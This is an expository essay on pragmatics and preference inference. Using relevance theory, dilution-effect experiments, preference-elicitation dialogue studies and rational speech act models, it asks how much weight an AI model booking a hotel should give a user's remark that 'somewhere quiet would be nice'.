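They illustrate the first part with an empty glass. If you happen to notice that a guest's glass is empty, you can conclude that the guest might like a drink, but if the guest waves the glass at you, you can conclude that they would like one. The glass is empty both times, but the guest's choice to show it to you supports a stronger conclusion.

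The remark about quiet works the same way. The assistant could already assume that this user, like most people, would rather not sleep above a busy road. It learns from "Somewhere quiet would be nice" that this user thought noise was worth raising for this booking.

### How the procedure reaches the salient reading

Wilson and Sperber also say that a hearer tests interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is as relevant as expected, or gives up. Stopping early is reasonable because a speaker who wants to be understood will choose words that bring the intended interpretation to mind first. For example, Peter asks Mary whether John has repaid her, and she answers, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter wants to know why John hasn't paid, and forgetting to go to a bank that holds money would explain it, so he never considers a river bank.

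Applied to the Lisbon request, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The user has said that somewhere quiet would be nice. The words leave open how quiet, and how nice compared with what.
2. The assistant presumes that the remark is worth processing. It has a hotel to choose, so it expects the remark to help with the choice.
3. The first premise that comes to mind is that noise spoils sleep and that some hotels are noisier than others.
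4. Given that premise, "quiet" means something like "quiet enough to sleep in".
5. The assistant concludes that quiet should count for more than it would have without the remark. This changes how it compares hotels, so the remark was worth processing and the assistant stops.

If the assistant took the remark as incidental, it would rank the hotels as it would have anyway, so processing the remark would have almost no effect. The exhaustive reading has a larger effect because it removes price, location and breakfast from the comparison. But the assistant reaches a satisfactory interpretation before the exhaustive one, and to continue it would have to ignore "for the conference" and the ordinary assumption that people care what they pay.

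This argument depends heavily on which interpretation comes to mind first, which relevance theory leaves to the hearer's psychology. The theory supports increasing the weight but doesn't settle by how much, because it sets only a loose lower limit. A five-word remark takes little effort to process, so even a small effect could justify it, such as letting quiet decide between two otherwise equal hotels. In the three-hotel example, raising the weight on quiet from 0.25 to 0.30 would leave the Avenue in first place, but the user, who hadn't seen the list, could still have thought the remark worth making.

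Wilson and Sperber distinguish between strong and weak implicatures. An implicature is strong if the hearer has to recover it to make adequate sense of the remark. It is weak if it is one of several similar conclusions, any of which would do, and the hearer is then partly responsible for choosing it. A strong implicature of the Lisbon request is that noise should count in the choice. It is at most a weak implicature that the user would pay €30 more for a quiet room, or put up with a tram ride, so an assistant that books the more expensive room is relying partly on its own guess.

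### Where the theory departs from Grice

Grice's hearer assumes the speaker is cooperating. Wilson and Sperber think the hearer doesn't need this assumption, since even a liar wants the audience to find the lie worth listening to. The difference affects how a hearer interprets silence. In Grice's framework, a speaker who is unwilling to give the required information has stopped cooperating, so their silence can't implicate that they are unwilling. The second part of the presumption allows for both unwillingness and inability, so it covers the junior employee who would rather not mention a tight budget and the user who didn't think of price while typing.

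The presumption covers only what the speaker was able to think of at the time, so its second part doesn't justify the exhaustive reading. If someone says, "I've already written a third of the paper," the audience can infer that they have written only a third, because the speaker knows how much is written and should have said so if it were more. But a user who cares about price may not have thought of it when making the request. Bond and colleagues' students left out objectives that they went on to rate as important.

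Wilson and Sperber also drop Grice's maxim of truthfulness. People usually speak loosely when they call a room silent, and a hearer who expects relevance will respond to a request for "somewhere silent" by looking for a quiet hotel, without first deciding that the user said something false. Wilson and Sperber don't rely on standard interpretations of the kind Levinson proposed, either. They cite evidence that people interpret even words like "bird" and "furniture" more broadly or narrowly depending on the situation. "Quiet" could reasonably mean one thing for a night before a talk and another for a week of writing.

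### The same details from a person and from a machine

If real hearers follow the presumption, a detail should count for more when a person chose to pass it on than when a machine picked it at random. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues tested this in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (1987), using a problem devised by Kahneman and Tversky. They told 44 German students that Hans K. had been picked at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The students also read that he was 45, married with four children, conservative, careful, ambitious and uninterested in politics, and that he spent his free time working on his house, sailing and solving mathematical puzzles. They then estimated the probability that he was an engineer.

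Some students believed a person had written this description, and others believed a computer had drawn the sentences at random from a file. The instructions presented the task either as a psychology problem, with a psychologist as the writer, or as a statistics problem, with an unspecified researcher as the writer.

| Task presented as | Description written by a person | Sentences drawn by a computer |
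|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics | 55% | 74% |

Without the description, the answer would be 30%. By Bayes' rule, raising it to 76% makes sense if the details are about seven times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer, while raising it to 40% makes sense if they are only about 1.6 times as likely. In the psychology version, the students therefore treated identical details as much stronger evidence when they believed a psychologist had written them. Schwarz and colleagues explain this by what Sperber and Wilson call the "guarantee of relevance", which entitles hearers to assume that whatever someone communicates bears on the matter at hand.

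In the statistics version the order reversed, though that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people who are thinking about statistics respect a random sample. If so, the students gave weight to details when the way they were picked seemed to suit the task, whether by an expert or by a sampling procedure. Each group had only 11 students, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

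A second experiment, with 48 American undergraduates, varied which information changed between questions. Students who judged two people from the same group gave estimates averaging 73%, and those who judged one person averaged 62%. Students who judged one person against two different mixes of engineers and lawyers averaged 51%. The students seem to have inferred that the experimenter wanted them to use whatever information changed.

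### When irrelevant details weaken relevant ones

Giving more weight to one piece of information often means giving less to another. In the dilution effect, irrelevant details tend to weaken the influence of relevant ones. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated this in 1981 by asking people to predict students' grades. People made confident predictions from the number of hours a student studied, but predicted grades closer to the average when they also learned something useless, such as how many plants the student kept.

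Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked whether people would resist the effect if they had to justify their predictions. The 160 undergraduates in their study read about Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and predicted his grade average. Some also read details that at least 80% of a separate group had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. The researchers told everyone that the information might not be useful, and to predict 3.0 if none of it was.

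The useless details diluted students' predictions more when the students had to justify themselves. Students whose answers were confidential made predictions 0.58 grade points from the average when they knew only the study hours, and 0.32 points from it when they also had the useless details. Among students who expected to explain their thinking in a taped interview, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11. General caution doesn't explain this, because the accountable students made bolder predictions than the others when the extra details pointed the same way as the study hours. A second task, about whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, showed a similar pattern.

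Some students' notes show them working hard to find a use for every detail. One took Robert's never having dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and so of poor grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. Tetlock and Boettger point out that this may be less foolish than it looks. People seldom say things that are irrelevant to the purpose of a conversation, so a participant who reads about Robert's tennis may sensibly assume that it is relevant. This is the conversational explanation of dilution. In a weighted average, any weight given to tennis reduces the weight given to study hours.

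The same could happen with a hotel request. If a user writes that they need to be near the venue, then adds that quiet and a view would be nice, an assistant that gives generous weight to every preference mentioned will give less weight to location.

### The dispute over the cause

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested the conversational explanation with judgments of a product. Useless information diluted the effect of good or bad information about the product, but not when participants were given reason to doubt that the ordinary rules of conversation applied. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, report that half the participants in that experiment read a warning that some of the information might not be relevant to their task.

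Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed the data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* and found weak support for this explanation at best. A new experiment with 224 participants found no support, and a meta-analysis of the available studies gave similar results. In that experiment, only people with a high personal need for structure, roughly a liking for order and clear answers, showed dilution. Igou defended the earlier work in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and argued that the motivational account had limits of its own. In *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened*, Kemmelmeier (2007) rejected the objections but accepted that Igou had raised an open question about how people's motivation to process information affects dilution.

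Even a clear effect of the warning would be hard to interpret. In a 2011 discussion of Igou's review, *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubted that such disclaimers change how people understand the words. He suggested that people use useless information because they find it hard to justify ignoring it, and that a disclaimer gives them a justification. That would fit Tetlock and Boettger's finding that dilution grew when people expected to explain themselves.

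Madsen and colleagues tried to reduce the experimenter's part in the conversation. Participants read a summary of a killing in Paris as if they were jurors. The useful evidence was that the defendant had argued with the victim about drugs and had threatened him. The irrelevant evidence was that the defendant took long strides and liked bright clothes. The evidence came either from witnesses or from no particular source. The table shows how much, on average, the 185 participants in the analysis changed their belief that the defendant had assaulted the victim, in points out of 100.

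| Source | Useful evidence only | Useful and irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No particular source | +9.3 | +4.8 |
| Witnesses | +7.4 | −1.4 |

Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that dilution has no conversational basis. They also quote Kemmelmeier's point that the effect appears in accounting audits, where the auditor may have to assume that the other side is being deceptive. But people expect lawyers to call witnesses for a reason, so a trial is a poor test of dilution without the guarantee of relevance. In a second study, 100 people predicted how a jury would react, and one of them made an inference about why someone chose to communicate, suggesting that the prosecution might lose credibility by calling a witness with nothing substantive to say.

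The second study also suggests, though not clearly, that the source matters. The predicted belief in guilt fell from 71.6 to 63.8 when an unreliable witness gave the irrelevant testimony, but there was no dilution when a reliable witness gave it. In that version, however, the unreliable witness had reported the threats, which had lowered belief in guilt, so there was no increase to dilute.

Experiments without a speaker are stronger evidence against the conversational explanation, because nobody chose the information to make a point. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early one by Shanteau, in which participants watched an experimenter draw beads from one of two boxes. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. After two white beads, participants gave the mostly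 white box a 69.3% chance on average. The next two beads, one white and one red, together favoured neither box, but the average fell to 64.0%, and after another such pair it fell to 60.6%. In Hotaling and colleagues' own experiment, 19 students matched blended photographs of faces to one of two families. Dilution was larger when the top and bottom halves of a face appeared side by side than when they formed a normal face.

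The main alternative explanation is that people judge by resemblance, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. A student who hardly studies resembles the typical student with bad grades, but less so if we also learn that he plays tennis and keeps plants. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart conclude from two experiments that useless details change how well a person seems to fit a category, so details typical of the category can eliminate or reverse the effect. In *The Moral Dilution Effect*, McHugh and Igou (2025) found dilution in judgments of moral character across four studies with 2,535 participants. Irrelevant details made good people seem less good and bad people less bad, and the effect was more robust for bad people. They also explain it by representativeness, although Igou had defended the conversational explanation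 in 2007.

Dilution clearly happens without conversation. Conversation may add to it, but there is little evidence that it does. The comparison between the psychologist and the computer is better evidence that hearers give weight to information because someone chose to mention it, since only the apparent source of the details changed. But this was one small experiment from decades ago.

### What hearers assume and why speakers speak

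All of these experiments measure what hearers do, so they don't show whether users who mention quiet care more about it. In Tetlock and Boettger's study, for example, the speakers were the experimenters, who mentioned Robert's tennis because it didn't matter.

By Bayes' rule, a mention of quiet is evidence that it matters to the user to the extent that people who care about quiet are more likely to mention it than people who don't. The experiments don't measure this difference. Suppose that 40% of conference travellers care a lot about quiet, and that 60% of them would mention it. If 20% of the other travellers would also mention it, a mention raises the probability that the user cares a lot from 40% to 67%. If 50% of the others would, it raises the probability only to 44%. These percentages are invented. Finding the real ones would require studying users, who may mention a criterion for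 reasons that have little to do with its importance.

Hearers' habits provide some indirect evidence. Schwarz and colleagues argue that trusting what people mention seldom leads to mistakes outside the laboratory, because ordinary speakers try to be relevant. That is plausible, but they assumed it without testing it. Speakers can also anticipate how hearers will respond. A user who expects the assistant to act on any remark about noise has a reason not to mention it if they don't want noise to affect the booking. This works only if users know roughly what the assistant does with such remarks, and many probably don't.

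Bond and colleagues' studies provide more direct evidence. Their internship seekers rated the objectives they had come up with on their own as only slightly more important than the ones they had missed. The comparison is inexact because participants rated importance rather than assigning weights, and listed their objectives rather than mentioning them in passing. Still, the gap in ratings is far smaller than the gap between quiet and the other criteria under the salient reading in the hotel example. An assistant with no other evidence should raise the weight on quiet by less than that example did.

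### What cancels the guarantee of relevance

Warning people that some information may be useless does not reliably stop them from assuming that everything mentioned is relevant. Igou and Bless reported that such a warning removed the dilution effect, in which useless details weaken the influence of useful ones. But Kemmelmeier disputes that result, and the students in Tetlock and Boettger's study used the useless details despite a similar hint. A user who says exactly which remark to disregard leaves much less doubt.

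A remark with no imaginable connection to the task should also lose the guarantee. Tetlock and Boettger predict that dilution would disappear if the extra information about Robert concerned methane storms on Jupiter, because even a determined reader couldn't use it to predict his grades. The reader would start to wonder about the speaker instead. They did not test this, and their students' notes suggest that people find uses for a remark unless it is very remote from the task.

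The guarantee also does not apply when nobody chose the information for the task, as with the sentences the computer drew for the psychology problem. Similarly, a hotel search may still have a "quiet" filter on from the user's last trip, or the user may paste in an itinerary that a colleague wrote for someone else.

Stored preferences need similar care. Suppose a user said they wanted a quiet hotel while making a booking in March. They chose to mention it for that booking. If the assistant retrieves the remark in October, the assistant has selected it, so the retrieval doesn't show that the user thinks it relevant now. The preference may still apply, but the assistant needs another reason to think so, and language models often act on stored preferences without one.

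## When a mention says little about importance

An assistant is right to treat a mention of "quiet" as incidental when something other than importance prompted it, so that users who care little about noise would have mentioned it nearly as often as users who care a lot.

### Other reasons to bring up quiet

People often mention a feature to identify an option. Suppose the assistant has shown the user the Convent, the Courtyard and the Avenue, and the user asks, "How far is the quiet one from the venue?" Here "the quiet one" just identifies the Convent, and "the expensive one" would have worked as well. "Book the quiet one" is harder to interpret, because the user has now chosen the Convent despite its price and location. The choice is good evidence that something about the Convent outweighs those drawbacks, but the word "quiet" is weak evidence that quiet is the reason, which could instead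 be the cloister. If the Convent is full and the user asks for "somewhere else that quiet", they are now using quiet as a criterion.

A user may also mention noise to justify a request they are making for another reason. Someone who wants to avoid a colleague might say, "Could you switch me to the Courtyard? The Avenue looks noisy," because nobody would question that reason. The assistant could reply that the Avenue has silent rooms at the back. If the user still wants to switch, noise probably wasn't the main reason. But some reasons are a better guide to what a person wants than the request itself. *Preference Extraction and Reasoning in Negotiation Dialogues* (Cadilhac, 2013) gives the example "Could you close the windows? I'm cold." The speaker wants to be warm, and closing the windows is only a means to that.

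Stories are harder to judge. A user writes, "My last conference hotel was over a nightclub, you can imagine. Anyway, three nights from the 12th, near the venue." The story could be small talk or a hint that the user wants a quiet hotel. "Anyway" suggests that the user is moving on from the story, whereas "so" would have made it a reason for what follows. Without either word, the assistant can check whether the story explains something else in the request, such as a preference for the top floor.

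If the assistant asks whether the user would like a quiet area or a lively one, the user may well answer "Quiet, I guess." This shows which option the user prefers but very little about how much it matters to them, because the assistant chose the topic and the user had to say something. The user gives more evidence that quiet matters by volunteering something the assistant didn't ask for, such as answering "Quiet, definitely, I'm speaking at nine" or bringing up noise again after the assistant has moved on to breakfast.

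Users also repeat what is on the screen. Booking sites put labels such as "quiet area" and "free cancellation" beside each hotel, and someone who types "quiet area, free cancellation" may just be copying them. The mention is still some evidence of what the user cares about, because they picked those two labels out of a dozen. "Somewhere I won't hear traffic" is better evidence, since the user had to think about noise to write it.

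### Modifiers that speakers use anyway

Psycholinguists have studied a similar problem with adjectives. Sedivy, Tanenhaus and colleagues (1999), in *Achieving Incremental Semantic Interpretation Through Contextual Representation*, tracked people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions to pick up objects. When people facing a tall glass and a tall pitcher heard "tall", they settled on the glass sooner if there was also a short glass. They seem to have assumed that a speaker would say "tall" only to tell one glass from another. Taking a modifier as a sign of this kind of contrast is called a contrastive inference.

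Color words are a less reliable sign that a speaker is contrasting one object with another. *Pragmatic Versus Form-Based Accounts of Referential Contrast* (Sedivy, 2003) found that hearers inferred a contrast for objects with a predictable color, such as a yellow banana, but not for objects that come in any color. People seldom call a banana yellow without a reason, but they will call a cup yellow whether or not another cup is nearby, so the word gives a hearer little reason to look for one.

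In *When Redundancy Is Useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) studied online games in which one player described an object so that a partner could pick it out. Speakers often mentioned a color that the partner didn't need, and did this much more with color than with size. They also mentioned unneeded colors more when the other objects varied more, and more for a blue banana than for a yellow one. Degen and colleagues explain this by supposing that words are slightly unreliable guides to objects, so an extra adjective can still help the partner find the right one. In *Production Expectations Modulate Contrastive Inference*, Kreiss and Degen (2020) found that hearers drew weaker contrastive inferences from modifiers that speakers were likely to use without needing them.

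By the same logic, "a nice quiet hotel" should raise the weight on quiet only slightly, because people write stock phrases like this and "not too expensive" with little thought. "A room away from the lift" should count for more, since few people would write it unless the lift bothered them. These experiments were about picking out objects, so they don't measure how much less a routine word reveals about what a person wants.

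### What the wording reveals

Linguists distinguish the main point of an utterance, called its at-issue content, from content that the speaker conveys on the side. One test is to ask what a hearer would deny by replying, "That's not true." If a user writes, "My partner, who wakes at the slightest noise, is coming too," the reply would deny that the partner is coming, not that the partner sleeps lightly. The remark about noise is therefore not at issue.

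An assistant that gave less weight to asides would make a serious mistake here, because the aside is the best evidence in the message that the hotel should be quiet. People often put facts in asides because they don't expect anyone to dispute them, which has little to do with how much the facts matter. But a main clause like "Somewhere quiet would be nice" could easily be an afterthought.

Hedges such as "maybe", "I guess" and "might" are also ambiguous. The user may be unsure what they want, want it only slightly, or be hedging out of politeness, which some probabilistic models represent as a separate motive. *PCQL* (Wärnestål, Degerstedt and Jönsson, 2007), a notation for conversations about preferences, separates hedging from the kind of preference expressed, so a user can hedge a simple liking, a comparison or a superlative. In its sample conversation, a user says, "I might like Human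 Clay better than Weathered," which expresses uncertainty about how two albums rank. Similarly, "I suppose quiet is the main thing" is hedged, but it ranks quiet above everything else.

Repetition helps a program find preferences, though it may not show how strong they are. In *Preference Extraction From Negotiation Dialogues*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the phrases in which people state what they want when arranging meetings or making bookings. They scored it with the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged phrases that do state preferences with the share of all preference phrases that the classifier finds. When the classifier could take into account whether a phrase occurred at least twice, its score rose from 84.3% to 86.8% for meetings and from 61.2% to 64.8% for bookings. Their explanation is that people repeat phrases about the main topic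 and tend to express preferences about that topic.

Repeating a preference does not always show that it matters more. Cadilhac and colleagues did not count a statement as a new preference if it was redundant or only explained an earlier one. For example, a speaker who has already excluded Fridays and adds "Fridays are bad" has not expressed a second preference. People also repeat each other, as in "you say you do not have anything open Thursday morning". If an assistant uses the word "quiet" in every reply, the user will probably start using it too.

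The order in which users mention criteria may reflect the order of the assistant's questions. *Interview and Delivery*, by Wärnestål, Degerstedt and Jönsson, describes a strategy for recommending films or music in which the system asks about general features, such as genre, before specific ones, such as actors. The order depends on what the interviewer considers important, although users can volunteer preferences in another order. When no item satisfies all the preferences, the system suggests dropping them one by one, starting with the last one it asked about. A user who cares more about the actor than the genre would then have to object when the system suggests dropping the actor first.

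Contrast is better evidence of importance when the user compares criteria directly, as in "Breakfast doesn't matter, but it has to be quiet." The word "but" alone is not enough. Cadilhac and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has class on Monday, "but, any time, after one or two I am free". The second part narrows the objection to only part of Monday. Another speaker has a meeting at three "but I could meet at one o'clock", and the annotators disagreed about whether the second part depended on the first.

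These signals may also work differently in different kinds of conversation. When Cadilhac and colleagues trained their classifier on meetings and tested it on bookings, it scored only 43.2%, while treating every noun phrase as a preference would have scored 44.1%. Removing the classifier's built-in vocabulary of days and times raised its score to 55.8%, but that is still a poor basis for deciding which remarks in a hotel request express preferences, let alone how much each one matters.

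### How people talk about their preferences

Recordings of people talking about films show how much of what they mention is not a statement of preference. For their study of dialogue strategies, Wärnestål and colleagues used 24 conversations in a living-room setting between a customer who wanted a film and a recommender with a laptop and a large film database. The pairs did not know each other's tastes. Wärnestål and colleagues classified what the customers said:

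| Type of customer utterance | Share |
|---|---|
| Preference statements | 50.7% |
| Factual questions about films | 28.6% |
| Repeats and clarifications | 14.5% |
| Irrelevant remarks | 6.2% |

Factual questions are hard to interpret. Someone who asks "What thrillers are there?" may want a thriller, or may be finding out what the database covers. The recommender systems that Wärnestål and colleagues built treat such questions as preferences. This is a reasonable guess if the person is looking for a film to watch, but a riskier one if they are just browsing.

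Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2019), in *Coached Conversational Preference Elicitation*, collected a larger set of conversations about films and tried not to influence how people described their preferences. Paid online workers talked to what sounded like a digital assistant, but a human operator typed its lines and a speech synthesizer read them aloud. The operators asked open questions, such as what the person had liked about a film, without listing possible answers. Some operators still suggested particular features, so Radlinski and colleagues attributed each film or feature to whoever mentioned it first, which let them separate prompted words from unprompted ones. An assistant could keep the same record of its own conversations.

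Their 502 conversations averaged 12.5 preferences about specific films and 5.5 about genres. But 40% of the conversations included neutral descriptions of films, and 66% included other statements, usually about whether the person had seen a film. People therefore often mentioned a film without saying whether they liked it.

Even careful readers found it hard to tell descriptions from preferences. In Radlinski and colleagues' study, two annotators independently marked 80 of the conversations, and 58% of their annotations matched exactly. In another 17%, they gave the same label but one selected a shorter stretch of text. In a further 6%, they selected the same text but labelled it differently, most often because one saw a neutral description and the other a preference. The annotators were the researchers themselves, and they had whole conversations to work from, which is more than an assistant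 has when it sees only "It's a quiet little place."

The questions shaped the answers too. People named a genre or category in 95% of the conversations and a person, such as an actor or director, in only 33%. But the operators were told to begin by asking what sort of films the person liked, which invites a genre as the answer, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that genre matters more to people. When they explained their tastes, they put more emphasis on the story, plot, characters and acting. Radlinski and colleagues argue that earlier collections of conversations often reflected the categories in existing systems. If a hotel assistant has fields for price, stars and distance, users will tend to mention those.

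The timing of a mention also matters. The customers in the living-room recordings usually started with simple preferences, asked questions to explore, and later refined their preferences by comparing options. Wärnestål and colleagues report that the customers commonly stated preferences after hearing search results. A user who mentions a quiet room in an opening request hasn't yet done any of this, and may not have considered what they would give up for one.

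### Scoring what people say by how and when they say it

Carberry, Chu-Carroll and Elzer (1999) also observed that people often don't know their preferences until they have to choose between alternatives. In *Constructing and Utilizing a Model of User Preferences in Collaborative Consultation Dialogues*, they proposed estimating the strength of a preference from both the form of an utterance and the circumstance in which the user produced it. Wärnestål and colleagues summarize the model and illustrate its three forms with films:

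- A direct statement expresses the preference openly, as in "I like Bruce Willis."
- An indirect one implies it, often through a question, as in "What thrillers are there?"
- A hedged one signals uncertainty, as in "I might like Pulp Fiction."

The model also distinguishes four circumstances, which could arise in a hotel search as follows:

| Circumstance | Example |
|---|---|
| Rejecting a proposal | "No, the Avenue is too noisy." |
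| Volunteering background | "I'm a light sleeper, and I need a hotel in Lisbon." |
| Volunteering a preference | "I'd like somewhere quiet." |
| Answering a question | "Quiet, I guess." |

A preference's score, positive or negative, depends on both how the user states it and in what circumstances. A direct statement made while rejecting a proposal gets −6, the strongest negative score. A positive preference expressed indirectly in answer to a question gets a moderate 3.

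Treating a rejection as strong evidence makes sense. In the three-hotel example, a user who turns down the Avenue because of noise gives up the cheapest room, the best breakfast and the most convenient location. That choice is evidence of how much quiet matters to the user relative to the other criteria, while "Quiet, I guess" is not. Still, "too noisy" may be an excuse. A score of 3, half the size of the score for a direct rejection, also seems too high for an answer that only implies a preference on a topic the system raised.

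A single score also can't distinguish a weak preference from a strong one that the system isn't sure about. The same three researchers had recorded strength and confidence separately in a 1994 system that advised students on university courses. *Adaptive Provision of Evaluation-Oriented Information* (Jameson, Schäfer and colleagues, 1995) reports that the system could record a strong negative preference for courses starting after 6 p.m., along with a confidence rating and a list of endorsements, meaning grounds for attributing the preference to the student. When predicting how a student would judge a course, the system used only features about which it had at least moderate confidence.

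Jameson and colleagues point out a weakness in this. A course might appeal strongly to a student because of a feature the system has no evidence about. The problem is worse with hotels, because an assistant confident only about the user's preference for quiet would compare hotels on quiet alone and book the Convent. Trying to avoid guesses about the other criteria would lead it to act on the exhaustive reading.

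Wärnestål and colleagues based a music recommender on the 1999 model but added weights for genre, artist and album, which always sum to 1. In one example, the weights are 0.5 for genre, 0.4 for artist and 0.1 for album. The user has said "I like rock" and "Creed is the best", but has only asked which electronic albums there are. Rock has a strength of 5, the band Creed has 6, and electronic music has 2. Multiplying strength by weight gives 2.5 for rock, 2.4 for Creed and 1.0 for electronic music.

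Users can set the weights themselves by saying, for example, that artist is more important than album. But the weights also typically change whenever someone mentions one of these categories, and raising one lowers the others. Suppose a mention of artists raised their weight to 0.5 and lowered genre's to 0.4. Creed would then contribute 3.0 and rock 2.0, which reverses their order. That would be reasonable if the user had said that the artist mattered, but less so if they had just asked who was singing. Wärnestål and colleagues used the recommender to check that their notation could express what such a system needs, and they left further evaluation with users for later work. Their results therefore don't show whether the scores or weights match what listeners care about.

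Jameson and colleagues' system, which plays a used-car seller, represents its belief about the weight a customer gives each criterion as a probability distribution. People are more likely to say "I'm especially interested in reliability" the more reliability matters to them, so when a customer says this, the system shifts the distribution towards higher weights without fixing a particular one.

The system interprets reactions in a similar way. If it says that a car has done 40,000 miles and the customer replies "That's good", it infers with near certainty that the news improved the customer's opinion of the car. It also indirectly raises the probability that mileage and reliability are important to the customer. Saying nothing counts as a possible reaction too. The probabilities linking opinions to reactions came indirectly from an unpublished study of what people say. Other probabilities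 in such a system may be just the designer's assumptions, but anyone can inspect them.

This approach can represent an incidental mention without a special rule. If users who care little about noise would say "Quiet, I guess" just as often as those who care a lot, the answer leaves the distribution over weights unchanged. If users who care little would say it somewhat less often, the expected weight on quiet should rise a little, and rational speech act models can calculate how much.

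## Rational speech act models, with a worked example

In a rational speech act (RSA) model, a listener infers meaning probabilistically by considering why a speaker would have chosen these words over others. For the hotel request, the model compares how likely the user would have been to write "Somewhere quiet would be nice" under each of the three readings. The model has three short equations, which are easier to follow in a simpler case.

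### The three equations

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model with a guessing game. A speaker and a listener both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these in mind and may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose the speaker says "blue".

The literal listener, L₀, knows what words mean but doesn't think about why anyone says them:

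L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here s is a state of the world (which object the speaker has in mind) and u is an utterance. P(s) is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone speaks. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the listener calculates the right-hand side for every state, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all three objects are equally likely under the prior, a literal listener who hears "blue" assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the blue square and the blue circle.

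The speaker, S₁, chooses words by predicting what the literal listener will make of them:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

log L₀(s | u) is the informativeness of the utterance, which rises with the probability the literal listener would give to the true state. C(u) is the cost, usually the effort of producing the words. The rationality parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the highest-scoring utterance. At α = 0 the speaker chooses at random, and as α grows the speaker comes closer to always picking that utterance.

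When α is 1 and all words cost the same, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker uses each word in proportion to L₀(s | u). A speaker who means the blue circle can say "circle", which the listener would interpret correctly with probability 1, or "blue", with probability 0.5. They therefore say "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so the speaker says "blue" half the time.

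The pragmatic listener, L₁, works backwards from the speaker's choice using Bayes' rule:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

The speaker would say "blue" with probability one-half if they meant the square and one-third if they meant the circle. On hearing "blue", this listener therefore gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4. The square is the better guess because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

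*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) points out that the speaker equation rewards truth, informativeness and economy, which match Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. Unlike Grice's pattern of argument, the model yields degrees of belief, so a strong prior can outweigh the inference. If the listener starts out 80% sure that the speaker means the circle, hearing "blue" lowers that only to 73%.

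### How well the model fits people

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 online participants. Each saw one set of three objects and divided 100 points among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group supplied the priors by betting on which object a speaker meant by a word unfamiliar to the participants. The third group was given a real word and bet on the object. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and treated all words as equally costly.

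The speaker equation's predictions correlated with the first group's bets at 0.98, and the full model's predictions correlated with the third group's at 0.99. The second correlation fell to 0.87 without the cases where the model gave an object a probability of 0 or 1.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they look. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that in about a third of the original trials the word fitted only one object, and in another 40% reasoning about the speaker could not have identified the object. Only about 17% were like the blue square example, where such reasoning gives an answer. In their own three experiments, the RSA model fitted the data no better than a model of a literal listener who also used the priors.

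Sikos and colleagues discuss an earlier replication that used only informative trials. One example had a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, and the model favors the green circle whether the word is "green" or "circle". In the prior task, only 12% of participants picked the green circle, while 30% picked the green square and 58% picked the blue circle. Putting those priors into the equations gives the first two columns below.

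| Word heard | Literal listener picks green circle | RSA listener picks green circle | Participants who picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 29% | 38% | 64% |
| "circle" | 17% | 24% | 35% |

Sikos and colleagues call these results mixed because most people who heard "circle" still chose the eye-catching blue one. But for both words, participants' choices differed from the literal prediction in the direction the model predicts, and by more than it predicts. People seem to reason about the speaker in some cases like these, though the simple model does not accurately predict how much.

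### The hotel request in numbers

Applying the equations to the hotel request requires treating each reading as a possible state of the user. The user may care only about quiet (exhaustive), care most about quiet (salient), or give quiet no special weight (incidental).

Suppose the assistant's priors for these users are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and their chances of volunteering "Somewhere quiet would be nice" are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. These numbers are assumed, because nobody has measured the real ones. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.05, 0.16 and 0.05, which add up to 0.26. Dividing each product by 0.26 gives the posterior, the probability of each reading after the remark.

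Now suppose the assistant had asked whether noise was a concern. Almost any user might then say that somewhere quiet would be nice, so the chances of saying it become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Reading | Prior | Chance if unprompted | Posterior | Chance if asked | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0.19** | 0.9 | **0.11** |
| Salient | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.62** | 0.9 | **0.42** |
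| Incidental | 0.5 | 0.1 | **0.19** | 0.8 | **0.47** |

The same remark makes the salient reading more likely than the incidental one when the user volunteers it, but the incidental reading stays slightly ahead when the assistant has asked. Users are much more likely to make the remark when asked, but how much the assistant should learn from it depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two readings. An unprompted remark is four times as likely from a user who cares most about quiet as from one who gives it no special weight. After a question, it is only 1.125 times as likely, so it barely changes what the assistant believed before.

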